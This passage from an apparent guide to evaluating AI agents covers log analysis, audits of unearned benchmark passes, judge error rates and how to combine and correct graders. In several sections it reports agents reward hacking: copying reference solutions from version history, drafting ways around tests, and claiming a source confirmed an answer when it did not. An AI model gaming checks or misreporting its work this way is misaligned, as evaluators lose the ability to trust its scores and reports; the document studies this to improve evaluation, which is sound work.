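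People checked 116 of the judge's flags and found that its precision was 87% for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94% for broken instructions on τ-bench, and 100% for double-checking on CORE-Bench. They didn't check the cheating flag this way, though the individual cases of cheating are convincing. They also didn't measure recall, because that would have meant reading many long traces the judge hadn't flagged, so nobody knows how many other cases of cheating it missed.

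### The case that log analysis is necessary

In May 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argued that all agent evaluations need this kind of reading. Log analysis covers an agent's instructions, steps and output, together with the grader's decision. Trace grading scores the agent, while log analysis can also find faults in the test. Their argument runs as follows:

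1. People rely on benchmark scores when they release or deploy agents. They infer that the score reflects ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will act safely.
2. Each inference can be wrong without any sign of it in the score.
3. Better benchmarks can't prevent this, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find.
4. Logs contain evidence of these problems that outcomes lack, and evaluators can extract it at a reasonable cost.

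The second premise is the best supported. In 13 of τ-bench's airline tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. A forbidden refund changes the database, so the state check could already fail such a run, but evaluators need the log to see that the customer persuaded the agent. Some differences don't affect the outcome. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it.

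One objection to the third premise is that an agent that finds a shortcut has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere. For example, copying a fix from a project's version history doesn't show that a coding agent can repair a bug nobody has fixed yet.

Cost is the main objection to the fourth premise. A judge may have to read traces of a million tokens several times while the evaluator refines the criteria, and the same money could pay for more tasks or repeated runs. People also have to check the judge, because its mistakes bring back the problem that log analysis was meant to solve. Kirgis and colleagues agree that good log analysis is expensive and say this is one reason it isn't standard practice. But they argue that a judge reads each trace only a few times, whereas the agent's model has to process its growing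 context at every step. Token counts from SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long coding tasks, support this argument. About 99.5% of the tokens in its runs were input, mostly earlier material that the harness had sent to the model again. Reading a trace once should therefore cost far less than another run, not counting the hours people spend on validation.

The argument is a good reason to read a sample of logs whenever an important decision depends on a score. It doesn't show that evaluators need to read every log, or that logs are always the best evidence. If a model memorised a solution during training, its log may look like ordinary work, and a test with new tasks would be more likely to reveal the memorisation.

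### Unearned passes on five benchmarks

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, published in September, examined only runs that had passed. The researchers work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro. They collected 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks and graded them in three stages:

1. A program looks for warning signs, such as access to version history or outside websites.
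2. A judge reads every run, whether or not the program flagged it, and labels the pass as legitimate, unearned or an unearned violation. A pass counts as legitimate unless there is evidence against it.
3. A second judge challenges the label. If the two disagree, another model decides.

"Violation" is their term for confirmed reward hacking. To use it, the judge needs evidence that the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or misrepresented its work. The judge also needs evidence that the agent did so knowingly, unless the act is deceptive in itself, and that the act affected the grade or was meant to. If any of this evidence is missing, the pass can still be unearned, but the act isn't a violation.

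In one violation, an agent was supposed to write a test file but instead downloaded the project's original and copied it. In another run, a web page returned only the opening lines of an article, yet the agent claimed that the article confirmed its answer. Nothing showed that this claim had produced the pass, so the judges labelled the pass unearned rather than a violation.

The following table adds up the published counts, with each task counted once for every model that passed it:

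| Benchmark | Tasks passed | Violations | Other unearned passes | Share unearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 458 | 138 | 35 | 37.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 125 | 12 | 17 | 23.2% |
| SWE Atlas (writing tests) | 312 | 15 | 7 | 7.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 559 | 22 | 6 | 5.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,937 | 9 | 52 | 3.1% |
| All five | 3,391 | 196 | 117 | 9.2% |

The total depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks, because more than half of the passes came from MCP-Atlas and 70% of the violations came from SWE-bench Pro. In many of the SWE-bench Pro cases, the agent could reach the reference solution through the project's version history.

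Removing unearned passes can change which model looks better. These are the SWE-bench Pro results for each model:

| Model | Tasks | Passed | Unearned | Remaining passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 31 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 73 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 4 | 92 |

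Fable 5 passed more tasks than Fable 5.1 but had fewer than half as many legitimate passes. It may have been able to solve more than the 13 tasks it passed legitimately, because an agent that copies a solution might have been able to write one. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task while the others had one, so it had more chances to pass and to commit a violation. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 104 of their tasks, so the set may have consisted of tasks they were already known to pass.

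The sharp fall in violations among the newest models is also hard to interpret, because Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same access to version history and the internet. That difference could explain part of the fall, so they don't attribute it to better alignment.

Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs to validate the judges. The researchers agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34, but with a kappa of only 0.25, because one label dominated. The published figures imply that this label was "unearned", so the sample is a weak test of whether the judges recognise legitimate passes. When the researchers also had to separate violations from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31 runs. The judges gave the same label as the researchers on all 31, which is encouraging for clear cases, but this comparison leaves out the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed.

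Some violations look more like poor work than gaming. One agent needed the start date of a malaria trial, noticed that the study it had found was about Ebola, and used that study's date anyway. The run passed, so the benchmark's reference answer may come from the same wrong study.

### Checking that a shortcut is closed

Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks. On one SWE-bench Pro task, their first repair blocked the route that an agent had used to reach protected material, and replaying the agent's recorded steps no longer worked. But one of seven fresh attempts found another copy of a hidden test. After the researchers removed that copy, no new attempt reached the protected material, and one passed legitimately.

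In another task, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot. Three models had passed by finding a published description online. The researchers then blocked internet access and gave each model three new attempts. Only one attempt, by Fable 5, succeeded, so the earlier passes were poor evidence that these models could do the work reliably.

### Suspicion scores in SWE-Marathon

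Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to block shortcuts in *SWE-Marathon* before testing began. Their 20 tasks are large software projects, such as writing a C compiler, with time limits of two to ten hours. They had agents search for ways to cheat and patched 12 exploits before release. They then ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs.

A judge read each run's trace, submitted files and grader output, then gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means honest work. A score of 0.3 or higher means the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, such as drafting a way around the tests. A score of 0.85 or higher means the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass.

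The judge scored 179 runs (13.8%) at 0.3 or higher, and 132 of these (10.2% of all runs) at 0.85 or higher. None of the 132 passed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted bypasses most often, in 26.0% and 22.0% of their runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. These are shares of all runs, so they can't be compared directly with Luo and colleagues' shares of passes.

There is little evidence that the judge is accurate. It evaluated each run only once, and Desai and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. They call their rates lower bounds because an exploit may leave no visible trace, but that holds only if the judge rarely flags runs that contain no exploit, and they didn't measure how often it does.

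The claim that the defences caught every bypass is weaker still, because the judge could see the grader's output, including signs that an anti-cheating check had been triggered. That made blocked bypasses easier to recognise than successful ones, which can look like honest passes. The large differences between models are more believable, unless the judge is better at recognising some models' exploits than others'.

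### Failures that hide ability

Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench is an example of the reverse problem. The grader required too many decimal places, and Anthropic also found ambiguous instructions and tasks with a random element whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. Kirgis and colleagues put the effect of the strict grading at 17%. If they mean percentage points, it explains about a third of the 53-point rise, and the less restrictive harness probably explains much of the rest.

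A grader can penalise an agent for following instructions. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Claude models lost credit for stopping at the stated target, while models that ignored the target did better.

The harness can cause similar confusion. In AssistantBench, agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but Kapoor and colleagues used a harness whose instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they couldn't answer, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

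Anthropic says a zero success rate over many attempts most often means the task is broken. Kirgis and colleagues used similar signs to look for faults in τ-bench's airline tasks, starting with those that almost every agent failed and those on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Judges then read the traces, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

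Without those tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the 25 removed tasks must have been about 1.6%. Removing the tasks that agents fail most often raises any score, so the manual review is better evidence than the increase that the tasks were faulty. A search that starts from failures is less likely to find tasks that are too easy to pass, so the corrected score could still be too high.

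### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because the benchmark produced both false passes and false failures. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining problems were too hard or broken. It audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and reports that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions.

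That is about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved every problem but failed the faulty tests would score at most about 84%, so the best models had little room left to improve their scores. The audit didn't cover the problems that models usually pass, where overly lenient tests would be more likely.

The other reason was contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems and their solutions during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated. Its problems come from public software projects, so a model may remember a fix instead of working it out. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* web page.

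OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Seven months later, Luo and colleagues found that it had the largest share of unearned passes among the five benchmarks they examined. Evaluators can fix leaks in the test environment by removing the solutions from it, but they can't remove solutions that a model has already learned.

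## How the checks combine

The lamp shop could grade its agents with five of the checks described so far. It could compare the tool calls with a reference list, inspect the refunds table, require an identity match before any refund, compare the final answer with the tool results, and try out the returns page in a browser. Each row of this table adds one fault to otherwise good work:

| Fault | Call list | Refunds table | Identity rule | Answer check | Browser test |
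|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds $60 and tells the customer $60 | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The agent promises a refund but never issues it | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| The agent skips the identity check | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The agent promises the money by tomorrow | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
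| The button on the returns page does nothing | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

The call list is redundant for the verdict here, because the refunds table or the identity rule catches every fault that the list catches. The list also rejects good runs that use a different sequence of calls. The shop could therefore leave it out of the verdict and keep it for debugging, where it shows which call went wrong. Each of the four remaining checks catches at least one fault that the other three miss.

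Overlapping checks protect against each other's mistakes only if they can be wrong for different reasons. Suppose a test's author mistakenly enters a $60 refund in the reference tool call, and running that call produces the expected refunds table. The tool-call check and the check on the refunds table will then both pass an agent that issues the wrong refund.

Whether a check is redundant also depends on what it is used for. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer-using agents, has 3,284 scored checks, 35% done by code and 65% by a judge. The two kinds ranked ten models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, so one kind would probably be enough for ranking models. But two kinds of check can produce the same ranking and still fail different runs, so both may be needed to find faults.

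### Three ways to reach one verdict

Anthropic lists three ways to combine graders: require all of them to pass, require their combined weighted score to reach a threshold, or mix the two.

In *CXBench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark, a run succeeds only if the outcome is right and the run passes both a rule check and a judge. A run with the right outcome but a faulty process counts as a "false pass", as in the lamp refund without an identity check. If any of a judge's individual findings is a failure, the benchmark changes the judge's overall verdict to a failure. This makes the verdict consistent with the findings, but it doesn't help if the judge misread the trace.

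A weighted sum lets good work in one area make up for a fault in another. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised phone agents, uses this formula for tasks that need both kinds of grading:

score = w × rule score + (1 − w) × judge score

The weight w is lower for tasks that depend more on the user's preferences. A weighted sum like this can give the wrong verdict when one requirement is essential. If the shop gives 0.4 to the refunds table and 0.2 each to the identity rule, the answer and the tone, a run that skips the identity check can still score 0.8. With a pass mark of 0.75, the shop would approve an agent that could refund the wrong person.

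Adding up the scores from the individual checks is better for measuring progress. Anthropic points out that a support agent that understands the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to issue the refund, is better than one that fails immediately. A single pass-or-fail grade would mark both as failures.

The mixed approach treats essential requirements as gates and scores the rest. In *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates test environments for agents, a forbidden action reduces the whole score to zero. Otherwise the completion score is a weighted sum in which the judge's share can't exceed 55%. The cap's stated purpose is to keep most of every score deterministic, but that would require a cap below 50%, since a judge with 55% of the weight leaves only 45% for code.

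For the lamp, the sensible gates are a single $80 refund, an identity match before it, and no other changes to the database. A judge can then grade how clearly the agent explained the refund. Giving the correct refund date should also be a gate, even though a judge may have to check it, because a wrong date would mislead the customer about when the money will arrive.

### Layered checks and shared mistakes

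Anthropic compares evaluation methods to slices of Swiss cheese, an analogy from safety engineering. Each method misses some failures, but another method can catch them. How well the combination works depends on whether the methods miss the same failures.

Take two checks that each accept 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and require a run to pass both. If 40% of runs truly succeed, the results are:

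| | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Reported success rate | Passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 20% | 48.0% | 75% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 81% | 4% | 34.8% | 93% |
| Two checks that err on the same runs | 90% | 20% | 48.0% | 75% |

If two checks each pass 20% of failed runs and their errors are independent, together they pass only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so the second check removes four fifths of the false passes. If the checks err on the same runs, the second removes none. Each added independent check also rejects more good work, a drawback missing from the cheese comparison. Five independent checks that each accept 90% of successes would together accept only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of them.

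Real checks fall somewhere between these extremes. If two checks each accept a share f of failures, and their errors on those runs have a correlation of r, the share that both accept is f² + r × f × (1 − f). With f = 0.2 and r = 0.39, that is about 10%, compared with 20% for either check alone and 4% for two checks with uncorrelated errors.

The 0.39 is the average correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured between the errors of nine judge models from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, much as a groundedness check does, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes:

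k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With judges this correlated, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while its best single judge was right on 71.8%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

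This is strong evidence against stacking similar judges, but Anthropic's layers, which include automated tests, monitoring, user feedback and human review, differ much more from one another. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tested a more varied mixture on programming problems by replacing one of seven judges with the result of running a fifth of each problem's tests. Changing one vote can change the majority only when the judges split four to three, which happened in 16.2% of cases. Replacing a vote on the majority side in those cases raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. However, the tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, so combining them with the judges was less accurate than using only the tests.

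The experiment favoured the tests because the full set of tests defined which solutions were correct, so a correct solution could never fail the smaller set. Even so, a check with much better evidence than the others should usually be a requirement instead of one vote in seven.

Results from Sun and colleagues also suggest that adding a different kind of evidence helps a verifier more than repeating the same check. They ran their VeriCUA verifier several times on the same saved Android environments, mostly difficult cases. Combining three passes without screenshots gave 80.9% agreement with the benchmark's scripts, only slightly better than the best single pass. Adding a pass that also used screenshots raised agreement to 87.0%, and screenshots still helped when the total number of passes stayed the same.

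*Claw-Eval* (2026) keeps the trace, the logs of the services the agent used, and a snapshot of the final environment. If a tool reports a refund it never made, the trace will wrongly show a refund, but the payment service's log should have no entry for it.

### Tool-Veritas

Alongside their audit of four benchmarks, Vaghasiya and colleagues built Tool-Veritas, which combines gates with a judge. After each turn, code tests conditions on the environment, such as whether a calendar event exists. If a required condition fails, the task fails. The judge assesses only what code can't test reliably, such as whether a confirmation message is adequate, and it can't overturn a failed condition. When a tool call returns an error, the agent has a limited chance to correct it, and Tool-Veritas separately records successes that follow a correction.

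Six models attempted 70 tasks each. Experts agreed with 401 of the 420 verdicts, or 95.5%:

| | Tool-Veritas passes | Tool-Veritas fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 346 | 19 | 365 |
| Experts fail | 0 | 55 | 55 |

All 19 errors were failing grades for runs the experts had passed. The 95.5% agreement with the experts is less impressive than it looks, because they passed 86.9% of the runs, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still high at about 0.83. There were no false positives, which is encouraging, but with only 55 failed runs the actual rate could be around 5%.

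The state conditions passed 348 runs and the final verdict passed 346, so the judge changed at most a couple of verdicts. The results are therefore evidence for well-written state conditions, but they provide very little evidence about the judge. The full combination still needs to be tested on tasks where tone or explanation often decides the result.

The designers also tested Tool-Veritas on their own tasks, which they could write to suit its conditions. Experts agreed with it more often than with the four benchmarks in the audit, but the designers acknowledge that the tasks and models differed. A fairer comparison would apply this kind of grading to other people's tasks.

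### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

Even when a judge is the best available grader, its pass rate isn't the agent's success rate. The two are related as follows:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Two of the judges that Rosset and colleagues tested on browser agents show how large the difference can be. The Universal Verifier had a recall of 68% and a false positive rate of 1%, while WebVoyager's original judge had 76% and 45%. If an agent truly succeeds 40% of the time, they report:

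- Universal Verifier: 0.40 × 0.68 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 27.8%
- WebVoyager's judge: 0.40 × 0.76 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 57.4%

One score is twice the other for the same agent. Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This is (0.278 − 0.01) / 0.67 = 40% for the Universal Verifier and (0.574 − 0.45) / 0.31 = 40% for WebVoyager's judge.

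Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978, in a paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models used as judges and added confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction and compares it with newer methods.

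The denominator, recall minus the false positive rate, also determines how much the judge shrinks differences between agents. A real gap of 10 points appears as 6.7 points with the Universal Verifier and 3.1 with WebVoyager's judge. Dividing by the denominator restores the gap, but when the denominator is small, it also magnifies any mistake in the error rates. The 45% false positive rate for WebVoyager's judge comes from about 59 failed runs, so it could easily be five points too high. If the true rate were 40%, the correction would turn the same 57.4% into an estimate of 48%.

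People have to label runs to measure a judge's error rates, and an evaluator could use those labels directly to estimate the success rate. Lee and colleagues give a formula for comparing the two options. Applied to this example, with 200 randomly chosen runs labelled by people and an unlimited number graded by the judge, it gives these standard errors:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points |
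| Universal Verifier, corrected | 3.2 points |
| WebVoyager's judge, corrected | 10.7 points |

Correcting WebVoyager's judge would therefore be much worse than using the 200 labels alone. Lee and colleagues found a similar result when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. Human labels alone would have been more precise than correcting any of the judges' verdicts. On a second benchmark, however, correcting GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts did better than human labels alone.

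PPI++, a newer method, starts from the pass rate in the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. For example, people might pass 40 of 100 labelled runs, while the judge passes 28% of those runs and 31% of a much larger set. The larger set seems slightly easier, so PPI++ raises the 40% estimate by two or three points. It makes a smaller adjustment when the judge is weak.

### When the correction fails

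The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's recall and false positive rate are the same on the new runs as on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that a change in the share of successes doesn't cause bias if those two rates stay fixed. But the rates may change when the agent does. For instance, the false positive rate can be higher for an agent that confidently reports false successes than for one that reports its failures. GPT-5's results with the Universal Verifier showed that error rates measured on one agent can imply an impossible success rate for another.

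Correcting scores for a grader's average recall can make a comparison between models worse, even when the grader agrees with experts 95.5% of the time. In a small example from the Tool-Veritas results, the experts passed 66 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 70 runs and 64 of GPT-4o-mini's, a gap of 3 percentage points. Tool-Veritas passed 66 and 58, a gap of 11 points, because it wrongly rejected six of GPT-4o-mini's successes and none of Sonnet's. Correcting both scores with the average recall across all six models widens the gap to 12 points.

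Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious failure on biology questions. These were exam questions and not agent runs, but the statistics are the same. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, and the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at recognising Gemma's right and wrong answers:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
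|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction ranked the wrong model first with high confidence. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overestimated its lead. Fiedler recommends publishing each model's recall and false positive rates, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when the rates differ between models. On mathematics questions, the differences in error rates could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still showed a clear winner between two practically tied models.

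A judge's error rate can also appear to differ between agents because the reference labels are wrong. Using the Universal Verifier's labels as the reference, Rosset and colleagues report that the judge of another web benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, passed 23% of Fara-7B's failures and 49% of GPT-5's. But the Universal Verifier marks many successful runs as failures, and GPT-5 has more successful runs to mislabel. If the verifier's error rates on human-labelled Online-Mind2Web runs apply to both agents, about 40% of GPT-5's supposed failures were successes, compared with 5% of Fara-7B's. A judge that passed 80% of successes and 20% of failures from both agents would then appear to pass 44% of GPT-5's failures and 23% of Fara-7B's. Most of the reported difference could therefore come from errors in the reference labels.

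### Undecided runs and human review

If a grader can return "unknown", the evaluation needs a rule for counting those runs. Of 100 lamp runs, the grader might pass 35, fail 45 and leave 20 undecided. Counting the undecided runs as failures gives a success rate of 35%, and leaving them out gives 35 of 80, or 44%. Even if every decided verdict is right, the true rate could be between 35% and 55%. The shop should report all three counts or have a person settle the 20 undecided runs. The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit took about 11 minutes a run, and at that pace 20 runs would take less than four hours.

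A grader that can abstain may look better than it is when its accuracy is measured only on the runs it decides. VeriCUA decided only 70% of the runs on ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, and was right on 91.6% of those. The other 30% were probably harder, so it would probably be less accurate on them.

It is also sensible to abstain when two checks disagree. Sun and colleagues treated a run as undecided when VeriCUA's passes reached opposite verdicts. This wrongly failed far fewer runs than a majority vote over the same passes. However, the vote counted abstentions as failures, which probably explains much of the difference.

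Reviewing only undecided runs would miss every confident mistake, so people also need to read random samples of passes and failures. These samples can correct the success rate without any assumption about other agents. If a judge passes 300 of 1,000 runs and fails 700, reviewers might read 50 of each and find 3 bad passes and 5 wrongly failed runs:

- real successes among the passes: 300 × 47/50 = 282
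- real successes among the failures: 700 × 5/50 = 70
- estimated success rate: (282 + 70) / 1,000 = 35.2%

Five mistakes out of 50 is a rough estimate, and the result depends mostly on it because the judge failed so many runs. Reviewing more failed runs would therefore help most. A shop worried about bad refunds should read more passes instead. If reviewers find no mistakes in 60 passes, up to about 5% of all passes could still be bad. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 passes with no mistakes, which takes 54 hours to read.

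Code checks take almost no time or compute by comparison, and automated verifiers fall in between. In one set of Android tests, VeriCUA used about 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds per run, while a checking program written by a model used 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds. It therefore makes sense to run the gates first. If a run has already failed because the refunds table is empty, a judge's opinion can't change the verdict, though a developer may still want that opinion to find out what went wrong.

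### Before and after release

Before release, the shop chooses the order, knows the right refund and can reset the database to try again. After release, requests come from real customers, and nobody has written down the right outcome for each one. Anthropic's guide lists ground truth as both a strength and a weakness of monitoring live systems. Monitoring shows what agents actually do, but it doesn't provide correct outcomes to compare against.

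Several checks still work if they don't need one:

| Question | Test before release | Check on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount right? | Compare the database with the reference | Compare the refund with the price in the order |
| Did an identity match come first? | Search the trace | Search the trace, or block the refund until there is one |
| Did the agent state the policy correctly? | Compare the answer with the policy text | Compare it with the text saved during the run |
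| Was a refund what the customer needed? | Compare with the expected outcome | Read a sample, and watch for complaints and repeat contacts |
| Does the returns page work? | Use it with a test order | Repeat the test order regularly and monitor errors |

Customers' complaints can reveal faults that no test covered, but Anthropic notes that feedback is sparse and tends to concern severe problems. Customers also have little reason to report errors in their favor, such as receiving $160 for an $80 lamp.

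When faults are rare, even a judge that did well in testing can raise mostly false alerts in live monitoring. If 1% of 10,000 refund conversations contain a fault, a judge that finds 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of good conversations will raise 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of the 585 alerts are correct, and reading them all would take about 105 hours. The shop could first run a simple check, such as comparing amounts in code, or use the judge only for large refunds.

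Timing also matters, because code can block a refund until the identity check succeeds, while a judge that grades the finished trace can only flag a bad refund after it has been paid. If a check before the refund gives no clear result, the agent can pass the request to a member of staff.

Error rates from release tests may not hold for live customers, who make requests that the test's authors didn't foresee. The shop therefore needs new human labels from live runs, especially after it changes the model, the harness or the returns policy. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of traces every week and turning the failures into new test tasks. Once someone has worked out the right refund for a failed request, the shop can test the next version of the agent on that request and compare its refund with the right one.
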